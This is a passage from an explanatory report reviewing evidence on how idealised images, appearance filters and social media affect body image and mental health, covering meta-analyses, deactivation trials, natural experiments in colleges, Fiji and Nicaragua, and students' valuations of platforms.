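Showing the original image may work better. Nerini, Matera and colleagues (2022) showed young women an enhanced Instagram photo with the unaltered version and a disclaimer. According to Dolan, this reduced their adoption of thin ideals and their acceptance of cosmetic surgery for social reasons. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026), an experiment with 265 women, tested a trend on Instagram and TikTok in which people post a posed or edited picture next to a realistic one. As its title indicates,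 body appreciation rose.

These experiments measured attitudes shortly after participants saw a few pictures, and the participants knew that each pair showed the same person. The experiments also combined several elements, so the benefit in Nerini's study may have come from the disclaimer, from seeing how much had changed, or from seeing an ordinary body, which raised satisfaction among the Spanish students without a disclaimer.

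If seeing the original is what helps, some products could offer this more easily than others. A live filter starts from unaltered video and a generative editor from a real photograph, so either could let viewers switch to the original, but a virtual influencer has no original to show. The person who posts the picture may also have good reason to refuse, because someone like Caroline Rocha would lose the benefit of the filter if every viewer could remove it.

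## How large the exposure effect is, and whether it replicates

Some experiments that show people idealised images have found harm to body image, and others have found little or no effect. Because their results vary, researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses repeatedly since 2002. Most of these meta-analyses found similar average effects, but researchers disagree about how much of the average effect is real, which viewers it comes from and whether an effect of that size matters.

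### The pooled estimates

The early meta-analyses covered mass media such as magazines and television. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* (Groesz, Levine and Murnen, 2002) pooled 25 studies that compared images of thin models with images of average-sized models, plus-size models or objects. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (Grabe, Ward and Hyde, 2008) combined 77 studies, but these included surveys as well as experiments, so the average does not reflect only the effect of seeing the pictures.

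Ferguson, Winegard and Winegard (2011), in *Who Is the Fairest One of All?*, a sceptical review, add the results of two more meta-analyses, by Holmstrom in 2004 and Want in 2009. They give most results as correlations. In an experiment with two equal groups, *r* measures how closely being in the group that saw the thin models goes with being dissatisfied, and it converts to *d* like this:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

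An *r* of 0.15 is therefore a *d* of about 0.30.

For social media, de Valle and colleagues (2021), in *Social media, body image, and the question of causation*, pooled 24 samples from experiments comparing idealised images with content unrelated to appearance. McComb and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, pooled randomised experiments from 48 articles with 7,679 participants.

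| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Harm to body image (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Groesz and colleagues (2002) | 25 studies, mass media | 0.30 |
| Holmstrom (2004) | Mass media | 0.16 |
| Grabe and colleagues (2008) | 77 experiments and surveys, mass media | 0.28 |
| Want (2009) | Mass media | 0.35 |
| de Valle and colleagues (2021) | 24 experimental samples, social media | 0.61 |
| McComb and colleagues (2023) | 48 articles on experiments, social media | 0.31 |

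The counts for Grabe and McComb include studies of other outcomes. Across body image, self-esteem, mental health and well-being together, McComb's average was 0.24.

The highest estimate, De Valle's 0.61, is the least secure, because it fell when the researchers removed outliers, though it remained statistically significant. Without that figure and Holmstrom's, the estimates run from 0.28 to 0.35, so the sceptics and the body-image researchers are mostly working from similar estimates, which both call small. The effect sounds smaller in some units than in others. Ferguson and colleagues point out that the variation in people's media use overlaps with less than 3% of the variation in their dissatisfaction. That corresponds to an *r* of 0.17, or a *d* of 0.35. With a *d* of that size, a woman who saw thin models would be less satisfied than a woman who did not about 60% of the time.

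These averages also don't quite measure whether a feed of edited friends does more harm than a feed of the same friends unedited, which is the question about filters. McComb and colleagues left out experiments that only compared attractive people with somewhat less attractive ones, a rule that seems to exclude Kleemans's comparison of edited and original selfies. In a separate review of 43 social media experiments, only three used pictures without filters or digital alteration as the control. That review did not calculate an average because the pictures and measures differed too much between studies.

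The size of the effect depends on what the control group sees. McComb and colleagues found a difference of 0.27 when the control group saw neutral content, but only 0.16 when it saw people who seemed worse off than the viewer. They had not expected this, because seeing someone worse off should make people feel better and so increase the difference. Perhaps any picture of a person makes viewers think about themselves, while a landscape does not. If so, part of the usual effect comes from seeing people at all, and replacing an ordinary selfie with a lightly smoothed one would probably do less harm than one would expect from the headline figures.

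### Publication bias

Publication bias can greatly inflate an average effect. McComb's 48 articles had about 160 participants each, or 80 per group if each compared two groups. If the true effect is 0.2 and many teams run experiments with 80 people per group, roughly one in four will find an effect of about 0.31 or more, the level needed for statistical significance. If journals publish only those results, the published average will be 0.4, twice the true effect.

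Ferguson and colleagues looked for publication bias in Grabe's data. Grabe's published table seemed to show larger effects in unpublished studies, the opposite of what bias would produce, but Grabe confirmed that this was a misprint. When Ferguson and colleagues reran the analysis, published and unpublished studies had about equal effects. After they removed one dissertation with much larger effects than the others, the correlation was about 0.17 in published studies and 0.12 in unpublished ones. The evidence for bias in these data therefore depends on dropping one study after seeing the results. Even the lower correlation, 0.12, is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.24.

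McComb and colleagues searched for dissertations, asked other researchers for unpublished data, and then tested for publication bias. They used a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so a gap on one side suggests that small studies with unwelcome results are missing. Their plot was lopsided. One statistical test also indicated that bias was likely, but another, Egger's regression, did not detect any. They then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds them. It added nine, which reduced the overall average from 0.24 to 0.18. The true correction could be larger, because trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals select strictly for significant results.

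Publication bias probably did not produce the whole effect. If idealised images did nothing, about one experiment in forty would still show significant harm by chance. To fill 48 articles with such results, researchers would have had to run some 1,900 experiments and leave nearly all of them unpublished, which is hard to believe. They would have needed far fewer if they measured body image in several ways and reported whichever measure showed harm. Even so, a real effect smaller than the published one fits the evidence better than no effect.

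### Participants who guess the aim

Ferguson and colleagues also argue that demand characteristics, the cues that let participants guess a study's purpose, inflate the effect. When McComb and colleagues scored the experiments for quality, two of the weakest areas were statistical power and keeping participants unaware of the purpose, though scores were often low because the articles reported too little to judge.

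Some patterns in the data don't fit this explanation well. Participants who see both thin and average-sized models should find the purpose easier to guess than those who see only one kind, yet Groesz and colleagues found stronger effects when each person saw only one kind. Ferguson and colleagues note that longer exposure or more pictures, which should also make the purpose easier to guess, tended to produce smaller effects. In McComb's data, people who used social media as usual were affected about as much as people who saw pictures chosen by the researchers.

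None of this rules out demand characteristics. Someone told to scroll through Instagram for a psychologist can guess that the psychologist expects them to feel worse, and may answer accordingly. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of participants that the pictures are expected to make people feel better. If their answers followed the hint, the pooled average would be partly an artefact. Separately, in a study where everyone sees both kinds of picture, the mood left by one set may carry over to the next and shrink the measured difference.

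The instructions participants receive affect the results. In *Does Media Literacy Mitigate Risk*, an experiment with 246 early adolescent girls, seeing thin models lowered body satisfaction among girls told to compare their looks with the models', but not among girls whose instructions concerned peer norms. Comparison itself may lower body satisfaction, or the girls may have guessed from the instruction what answer was expected.

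Another problem is that pictures of thin models often differ from the control pictures in more than thinness. The models may also be prettier, better dressed or better lit. Whyte, Newman and Voss (2016), in *A Confound-Free Test of the Effects of Thin-Ideal Media Images*, tried to remove these differences and found a small effect. This result casts more doubt on estimates like de Valle's 0.61 than on the others.

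### Which viewers the effect comes from

*Does Media Literacy Mitigate Risk* reports that Ferguson's 2013 meta-analysis found effects only in people who were already vulnerable. Body-image researchers accept much of this. Groesz and colleagues found stronger effects in people prone to worry about thinness, and other experiments have found that some viewers feel no worse, or even better, after seeing thin models.

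The two sides disagree about how reassuring this is. By Ferguson and colleagues' own figures, 40% to 50% of women in Western societies express some dissatisfaction with their bodies, so an effect confined to dissatisfied viewers could reach almost half of women in those societies. The effect on teenagers is less certain. Groesz and colleagues found stronger effects in people under 19, while McComb and colleagues found no difference by age but had data on few teenagers. Only two of the 43 experiments in the separate review studied adolescents.

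Michael Levine and Sarah Murnen, who worked on the 2002 meta-analysis, are often on the other side of this argument. Levine (2009), in *Combating the Negative Impact of Mass Media*, wrote that the media had influenced body image and eating for more than a century. In a review from the same year, he and Murnen were more cautious, judging that mass media met most of the criteria for a cause of negative body image and disordered eating, but that researchers should for now call them a risk factor that might later prove to be a cause. In their account, media work alongside family, friends and genes, so we should expect a small effect. Ferguson and colleagues object only that supporters of this theory exaggerate how much media contribute compared with other factors, especially competition with peers.

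Ferguson and colleagues consider the girls in one's own school more important than fashion magazines, but a classmate's filtered selfie belongs to both categories. Someone who accepts their objection should worry less about models and possibly more about friends with filters. McComb and colleagues also describe a 2018 meta-analysis by Gerber and colleagues, covering more than 60 years of research on social comparison, in which upward comparisons were more potent when the other person was close to the participant. But the outcomes were mostly people's judgments of their own abilities and performance, and Gerber found no significant effect on mood or self-esteem.

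Researchers who suspect a larger harm also argue that experiments understate it. If everyone has already seen thousands of idealised images, fifteen more can hardly make a difference, and the experiment will miss much of the effect of the earlier ones. Ferguson and colleagues call this argument reasonable but reply that surveys comparing people who see a lot of media with people who see little find equally small links.

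The reply works if the harm depends on how many pictures a person sees herself, but not if it comes from a standard that everyone around her shares. In the worked example of the filter that leaves everyone 3*s* worse off, heavy and light users both bear the loss, so a survey of individuals would miss it for the same reason the 1% trial did. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the general point in 1985 when he argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. But the argument from saturation can excuse any null result, so it should carry little weight until someone compares groups that differ in their exposure.

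### Whether the experiments replicate

The pooled experiments gave fairly similar results. McComb and colleagues estimated that 40% of the variation in their results came from real differences between studies or outcomes, and the rest from chance. They considered 40% low. Teams using different pictures and questions have replicated the general finding many times. But the results could also look consistent if journals published only positive ones. A direct replication, in which a new team repeats an experiment with the same materials, is a stricter test.

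For most of these studies that is impossible, because nobody else has the pictures. Smailes, Aleksandra and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image*, checked the 36 articles that de Valle's team had collected. Only two made all their images available. Twelve of the 38 studies in those articles gave only a general description, such as thin, attractive women from popular influencers' accounts. Sharing had not clearly become more common between 2012 and 2021. Smailes and colleagues suggest that some researchers fear breaking copyright by sharing celebrities' photographs.

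This makes disagreements hard to settle. When a new experiment finds no effect, the original researchers can reply that its models were not attractive enough, and nobody can check. Smailes and colleagues add that some of the apparent inconsistency between studies may come from their using different pictures.

Preregistration prevents researchers from quietly switching to whichever outcome worked, because their plan is already public. The preregistered influencer experiment at Pepperdine supports the older findings on bodies but not those on faces. The evidence is therefore weakest for faces, the main thing appearance filters alter.

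Mansfield and colleagues (2025) examined recent reviews of how technology affects young people's mental health and found recurring shortcomings. They want researchers to fix these before many studies on AI and children repeat them.

### Experiments that cut social media use

Researchers have a similar disagreement about experiments in which people give up or limit social media. These experiments are a poor guide to the effects of filters, because people who leave Instagram also lose messages, jokes and news. But they last for days or weeks, and most measure mood or depression, which matter more than a rating on a visual analogue scale.

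In 2024 Ferguson pooled 27 such experiments and concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. He thought this undermined the claim that spending less time on social media would improve teenagers' mental health. The Shores of Academia blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* replied that his design was invalid and his data contained errors. In *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Rausch and Haidt also reported errors in his effect sizes and sample sizes, and argued that experiments lasting several weeks did show benefits.

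Rausch and Haidt's own analysis had a basic weakness, because it averaged the effects without giving larger studies more weight. Jané (2024) criticised this on statistical grounds in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, without taking a side on whether social media is harmful. When Rausch and Haidt still concluded that the results "clearly indicate" an improvement, Jané wrote in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* that their analysis could not support that conclusion.

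Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed Ferguson's data with a standard method. They dropped seven studies that had not asked anyone to cut down on social media, then separated experiments shorter than a week from longer ones. People ended up worse off in the short experiments and better off in the longer ones. An average over both kinds could therefore be close to zero even though each kind had an effect.

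Other teams have since run new literature searches. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) looked at well-being in *The effects of social media restriction*. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only studies in which people stopped using social media completely. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) and the preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) both report on depression.

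| Meta-analysis | Studies | Outcome | Benefit of cutting down (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson (2024) | 27 | Mental health | Not distinguishable from 0 |
| Thrul and colleagues (2025), under a week | Part of Ferguson's set | Mental health | -0.18 |
| Thrul and colleagues (2025), a week or longer | Part of Ferguson's set | Mental health | 0.16 |
| *The effects of social media abstinence* (2025) | 10 | Mood and life satisfaction | No significant effect |
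| Burnell and colleagues (2025) | 32 | Well-being | 0.17 |
| *Reducing Social Media Use* (2025) | 10 | Depression | 0.25 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints* (2026) | 35 | Depression | 0.22 |

Most of the newer averages are around 0.2, so the claim that there is no effect looks weaker than it did in 2024, but Burnell and colleagues call their result only weak support for restricting social media. The meta-analyses probably share many trials, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The evidence for Thrul's split at one week is mixed. The 2026 preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials, but Burnell found no consistent pattern by length, and neither of the two smaller 2025 meta-analyses found a significant one.

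Participants guessing the aim is an even bigger problem in these trials than in the picture studies. A student who gives up Instagram for three weeks knows she has done so and has probably read that it will make her happier, so an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations in her own ratings could come partly from that expectation. The trials also change one person at a time. A student who quits still has friends who post, and she may miss out on plans they make without her, so the results may not match what would happen if they all quit.

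The 2026 preprint estimates that a short-term cut in social media use worldwide could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. A modest shift in average scores can mean a large difference in the number of cases, but only under particular conditions.

### A small shift across ten million people

The earlier clinic example assumed that everyone's dissatisfaction rose by 0.1 standard deviations, about a third of the usual pooled estimate. If 10% of people start above a lower cut-off that marks a serious problem, the same shift raises that share to 11.9%. In a population of ten million, that is about 187,000 more people, although hardly anyone would notice a change of that size in herself. Rose's prevention paradox is the corresponding fact about prevention, that a measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person in it.

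The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in 2019 that an effect that is very small on a single occasion can become important if the occasion recurs, provided researchers have estimated it reliably. Upward comparison is a good candidate because it recurs so often. McComb and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook users made about three comparisons every 20 minutes, while earlier research on life offline found roughly one a day. In the same study, people who browsed their own accounts felt worse after individual posts, and these drops in mood added up over the session.

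These effects may or may not add up over weeks, depending on whether they fade completely. Suppose that a session lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and that half of the remaining loss disappears every ten minutes. Less than 0.005 is left after an hour and almost nothing by the next morning, so the losses don't accumulate. But if 1% of each loss never fades, a month of daily sessions leaves a lasting drop of about 0.1 standard deviations. These two cases would look the same in most of the 43 experiments in the separate review, because people usually saw the pictures once, for one to ten minutes, and answered the questions immediately afterwards.

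If the losses fade quickly, 187,000 overstates how many extra people would be above the cut-off at any one time. People spend a little over two hours a day on social media, about an eighth of their waking time. If the shift of 0.1 lasted only while they were scrolling, about 23,000 more people than usual would be above the cut-off at a typical waking moment, and they would drop back soon after putting down the phone. This would be unpleasant for them, but such a brief rise would not make them patients.

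The calculation fails if the effect is an artefact. If participants shade their answers by 0.1 standard deviations to please a researcher, the result is still 187,000, and multiplying by ten million only makes the error look more important. Maximilian Primbs and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2023, in a reply to psychologists who had defended small effects. They argued that anyone who says a small effect matters at scale must provide evidence for that claim, or at least an argument that could be proved wrong, because otherwise the same reasoning would make every small effect important.

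If Ferguson is right that only dissatisfied viewers are affected, the same average effect could give more people a serious problem. Suppose the average shift is still 0.1, but the most dissatisfied fifth of people each move by 0.5 and nobody else moves. Everyone in that fifth then ends up above the cut-off, and the share with a serious problem doubles from 10% to 20%. That is a million more people, compared with 187,000 if everyone moves by 0.1. The example is extreme, and it requires the shift to last. But it shows that a developer who measures only the average change in satisfaction could miss most of the harm, even with an experiment large enough to measure that average precisely.

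## Field and natural experiments in which whole groups change

Most experiments on filters and idealised images change the experience of individual participants but not of the people around them. Like the hypothetical trial on 1% of users, these experiments miss any loss that users and non-users share.

A little notation makes this problem of interference precise. Write *Y*(1,1) for a girl's well-being when she and everyone around her use a filter, *Y*(0,1) for her well-being when everyone uses it except her, and *Y*(0,0) for her well-being when nobody does. Then

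$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] + \big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The left side is the effect of giving the filter to everyone. The first bracket is the private effect, which is what a person gains or loses by using the filter when everyone else already does. The second is the spillover, which is the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use it. A trial that randomises individuals estimates the private effect at the share of people using the filter at the time. It cannot estimate the spillover because it never observes anyone in a world without the filter.

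In a group-randomised trial, researchers assign whole schools, towns or friendship networks to have the filter or go without it. They can also vary saturation, for instance by giving the filter to a quarter of pupils in some schools and three-quarters in others. They then compare pupils without the filter in the two sets of schools.

Such trials have to be very large. Pupils at one school resemble each other, so 500 from the same school provide less information than 500 from all over the country. If each school has *m* pupils, and a share *ρ* of the variation in their answers lies between schools, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With 500 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.02, that is about eleven times as many. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,100 people in an individual trial, but about 34,000 pupils in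 70 schools.

The studies below are about whole platforms or television, so none isolates the effect of appearance filters. Most rely on a change that happened for reasons unrelated to the research.

### When one person leaves

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. They randomly chose a group from the 61% who named less than $102 and paid them to deactivate. They then checked the group's profiles and found that over 90% stayed off Facebook.

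Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly on watching television alone and seeing friends and family. At the end of the trial, they scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index of well-being, and about 80% agreed that leaving had been good for them. They also knew less about the news. The gain in well-being could have come from fewer comparisons with other people or from more time with friends, but the trial could not separate the two.

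A much larger trial found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the sample sizes were 19,857 and 15,585, and eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta. The magazine concludes that the study found little evidence of harm, which seems fair for the average user. With an effect of 0.060, a randomly chosen person who left Facebook would be better off than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 52% of the time.

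Two details make the result less reassuring for young women. The control group also left the platform for the first of the six weeks, so any lasting benefit from that week would make the difference look smaller. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25, the group that most experiments on idealised images recruit, accounted for the Instagram effect. But exploratory findings often fail to replicate, and the index did not include body image.

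Two smaller trials did measure body image. Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) recruited 220 Canadians aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, and asked half of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Those who cut down felt better about their appearance and weight afterwards, while the others did not change. Smith, Mills and Samson (2024), in *Out of the loop*, asked half of 66 female students to give up social media for a week, and these students ended up more satisfied with their bodies than the rest. Both results fit the pooled evidence that cutting down helps, but participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers.

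Deactivation trials capture more of the harm than an individual trial of a filter would. A woman who deactivates her account stops seeing her friends' pictures, so the trial captures any harm that reached her through her own screen, but not harm that reaches her through other people, such as friends who still judge her by a standard they picked up online. The trial also includes the loss from missing her friends' plans, which would largely disappear if everyone left. Allcott and colleagues warned in 2019 that deactivating a large share of users would probably have different effects from those they measured.

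### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a deactivation study called Project Mercury. Most of what is known about it comes from a filing by lawyers suing Meta on behalf of US school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the internal documents quoted in the filing. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work and internally attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's conduct.

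Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Firstpost reports that he also objected that the public account relied on context supplied by the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyers did choose the quotations, and the underlying documents were not public when they filed.

Participants' expectations can affect the results of any deactivation trial, so the objection about the media narrative is reasonable. Allcott and colleagues looked for such an effect in their 2018 experiment and found no evidence of it.

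Even so, Project Mercury adds little to the published estimates, because the press accounts give neither an effect size nor the number of participants. The drop in social comparison is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who are off Facebook cannot compare themselves with people on it, so some decline is almost automatic. It would be more useful to know whether they compare themselves less with others overall.

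Documents about Meta's wider approach to research became public in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) argues in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* that the documents include explicit plans to bias the design of studies. Whatever Meta intended, the choice between randomising individuals and randomising groups can bias a study's result. A company that ran only individual trials would keep missing any harm that spreads between people, even if it ran them honestly.

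### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years. Because students needed a college email address to join, whole campuses gained access at once. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates when 775 colleges gained access with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health.

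They used difference-in-differences. Suppose that a score for poor mental health rises from 10 to 13 at a college that gets Facebook, and from 8 to 9 at one that does not have it yet. The score rose by 3 at the first college and by 1 at the second, so the estimated effect is 2. The estimate is correct only if the scores at both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, an assumption known as parallel trends.

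Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues equate to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was larger among students already at higher risk and grew with the number of semesters students had access. The survey also covered students who had not joined, so the estimate includes any effect on them when about 85% of their classmates had signed up.

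The college figure is therefore an estimate of the left side of the equation, while the deactivation trials estimate the private effect. If Facebook did much of its harm through other people, the college figure should be clearly larger. For depression alone, however, Braghieri and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, against 0.09 in the 2018 deactivation trial. They consider this consistent with most of the harm coming from people's own use, but warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method. The comparison is some evidence against a large spillover, though it concerns depression and not looks.

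The study provides little evidence about appearance. The estimates for anorexia and bulimia are close to zero, though both disorders are rare, so a survey could easily miss a small change. Braghieri and colleagues find signs of social comparison. Facebook's effects were stronger among students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. These are comparisons of social lives, which can be painful even for students who aren't thinking about their looks.

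Dean Eckles, who studies social networks and has worked for Facebook, doubts the main result. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), he notes that it depends on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges. The elite students already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to it. Groups that started that far apart may also have been changing at different rates. Without the first group of colleges to get Facebook, the estimate drops to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group.

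Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group may bias the estimate downwards, because its students were at higher risk and had access for longest. Eckles answered that a higher risk at the start makes the assumption of parallel trends less credible. A second analysis in Braghieri and colleagues' paper partly addresses this concern. It compares students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed for different lengths of time, so it does not need the colleges to follow parallel trends. It also found worse mental health with longer exposure. The effect is probably real but less certain than its standard error suggests. Eckles calls the approach promising because it can account for the effects of peers' use.

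A larger change of this kind is under way in Australia, which in December 2025 barred under-16s from holding accounts on platforms such as Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, notes that the ban comes amid a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. The ban removes whole friendship groups at once, as a good test of spillovers should. But one country is only one group, and researchers cannot know how its teenagers would have fared without the ban. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds reintroduces interference, because the older ones lose their younger friends from their feeds.

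### Television in Fiji and Nicaragua

The arrival of television in some communities is a better test of whether pictures can change a group's idea of beauty than the arrival of Facebook among students. Those communities had seen few idealised images of any kind, while the students had grown up with magazines and films.

The best-known case is Fiji, where people traditionally admired robust bodies and dieting was rare. Anne Becker, an anthropologist and psychiatrist, surveyed 63 teenage schoolgirls in one province in 1995, within weeks of television arriving there, and another 65 in 1998. The share whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested disordered eating rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. No girl in the first survey reported vomiting to control her weight, but 11.3% did in the second. In interviews, girls talked about wanting to look like the characters they watched.

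With so few girls, the true increase in the first figure could be from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The two surveys also covered different girls, and Becker had no comparison region without television, so she could not separate the effect of television from the effects of other changes in Fiji over those three years.

Becker and colleagues (2011) surveyed 523 Fijian girls and found that disordered eating was associated with both a girl's own exposure to mass media and her friends' exposure. After adjustment for other factors, only the friends' exposure was still associated with it. A trial that took away one girl's television would miss this kind of effect, which is a form of interference. But because the study was a survey, the association may instead arise because girls who worry about their weight choose friends who watch more.

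*Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*, by Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues, had the comparison groups that Becker's first study lacked, because some villages in the remote part of Nicaragua it covered had regular access to television and others did not. People who watched more television preferred slimmer female figures, even after the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, education, income and hunger. Over time, some of those who began to watch more shifted towards preferring slimmer figures. In an experiment, people who had seen little television looked at pictures of women's bodies, and their preferences shifted towards the bodies shown.

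The studies are more convincing together than any one is alone. The comparison of villages shows the pattern in ordinary life, but other differences between the villages could explain it. The experiment rules out those differences but covers only a short time. Hunger was the most plausible rival explanation, since people who are short of food may well prefer heavier bodies. The research programme also recruited 112 people from three villages that differed in both television and nutrition, and television was the likelier explanation for their preferences.

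Young (2020) explains why such an ideal matters there. In one of the villages with television, the favourite figure had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 22.5. A woman of that size who lost 6.4 kilograms in a bad fishing season would drop to 19.3, only just in the healthy range.

But the researchers in Nicaragua measured which bodies people found attractive, not how women felt about their own, and a woman can admire a slimmer figure without disliking hers. None of this work concerned faces. *Body size preferences in Nicaragua* lists several ways to shift an ideal, including simple visual exposure and associating a body type with traits that people want. Actresses on television tend to be rich and admired as well as thin, whereas a filter smooths a classmate's skin without changing her status. If the change in the villages came from association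 with wealth, filtered selfies should have a weaker effect. If it came from exposure alone, they could have a stronger one, because people see them so often.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

The college and television studies estimate the total effect on a community but cannot separate its private and social parts. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) separated them by asking US college students to put a price on each.

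They asked users of TikTok or Instagram three questions. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks if nobody else did? How much would you need if the other participating students at your university had also been asked to deactivate for money? Would you want all participating students, including you, to deactivate together, and how much would you pay or need to be paid for that? For the individual payments, a computer drew a random offer, and a student would receive it only if she had been willing to accept less. If she overstated her price, she could miss a deal she wanted, so she had a reason to answer truthfully.

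| Average value of four weeks of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user who would quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if other participating students had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, if all participating students would quit together | -$24 | -$6 |
| To a non-user, if the users would quit | -$65 | -$39 |

A negative number means that students would pay to make the platform go away. The average TikTok user demanded $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to leave together. The private effect in the equation is therefore $55, and the total is -$24. The spillover is the difference, -$24 - $55 = -$79, which is what it costs a user to be the only person without TikTok. As in the invented filter example, users were worse off than if TikTok did not exist, but leaving alone would have made them even worse off. For Instagram, the spillover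 is -$53.

Standard measures of consumer value use only the payment a person would need to quit while others stay, and would count TikTok as a clear benefit. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Users' answers varied widely around the average. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would. The median Instagram user wanted $10 in compensation. So Instagram, which is more closely associated with beauty filters, is the weaker example of a trap.

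Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students would give any technology a negative value on the third question because they like the idea of a campus without phones. The value of map apps fell when the question covered everyone, but it stayed large and positive.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who agree to a deactivation study probably like the platform less. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The campus-wide deactivation also never happened, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up and no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram experiment had, on average, put the chance of it happening at 45%, so they had some reason to answer carefully.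 But they were predicting how they would feel on a campus without Instagram, which none of them had tried.

Instagram would also have stayed active outside the campus. Students estimated that about 60% of their mutual friends on the platform were fellow college students, so the rest of their feed would have continued. They might value a ban on everyone more than the experiment suggests, or less if they rely on Instagram to keep up with friends from home.

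In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue that a company in this position can raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who do not use it. They recommend regulating features that do this. A filter could have the same effect without anyone intending it, if people adopted it only to keep pace with their friends' pictures.

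### From a whole platform to one filter

A single feature of a platform, such as a filter, can do more harm than the platform as a whole, because the platform's effect is a net figure. Leaving Instagram improves people's emotional state by only 0.04 standard deviations, but suppose that messages from friends improve mood by 0.10 and idealised pictures lower it by 0.14. Leaving would then bring a gain of 0.04, although the pictures alone did more than three times as much harm. It is equally possible that the pictures do nothing and that people feel better because they sleep more. The platform studies cannot show which explanation is right.

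The version of Facebook that reached colleges in 2004 was especially unlike an appearance filter. Eckles notes that it had no feed and no general photo sharing, so any effects it had on students did not come from a stream of retouched faces.

Removing a filter also differs from removing a platform because people would still post pictures, and would still pose, stand in good light and choose their best photo. The television studies compared idealised images with very few images, but a teenager today without filters would still see carefully selected selfies. The television results are therefore a poor guide to the size of filters' effect, though they do support the idea that a community's standard of beauty can move when its pictures change.

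The valuation experiment is the easiest to adapt because researchers would only need to change the question. They could ask students how much they would need to be paid to have appearance filters switched off on their own account for a month, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have them switched off for everyone at their university. If students wanted payment in the first case but would pay in the second, filters would be the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. If they wanted payment in both, most of them would prefer that everyone keep the filters, at least as far as they could foresee. But the answers would still be dollar valuations, and a girl may not know how much of her dissatisfaction with her face comes from her friends' filters. To learn that, researchers would have to switch the filters off in some schools and not in others.

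## Surveys, panel studies and clinical reports

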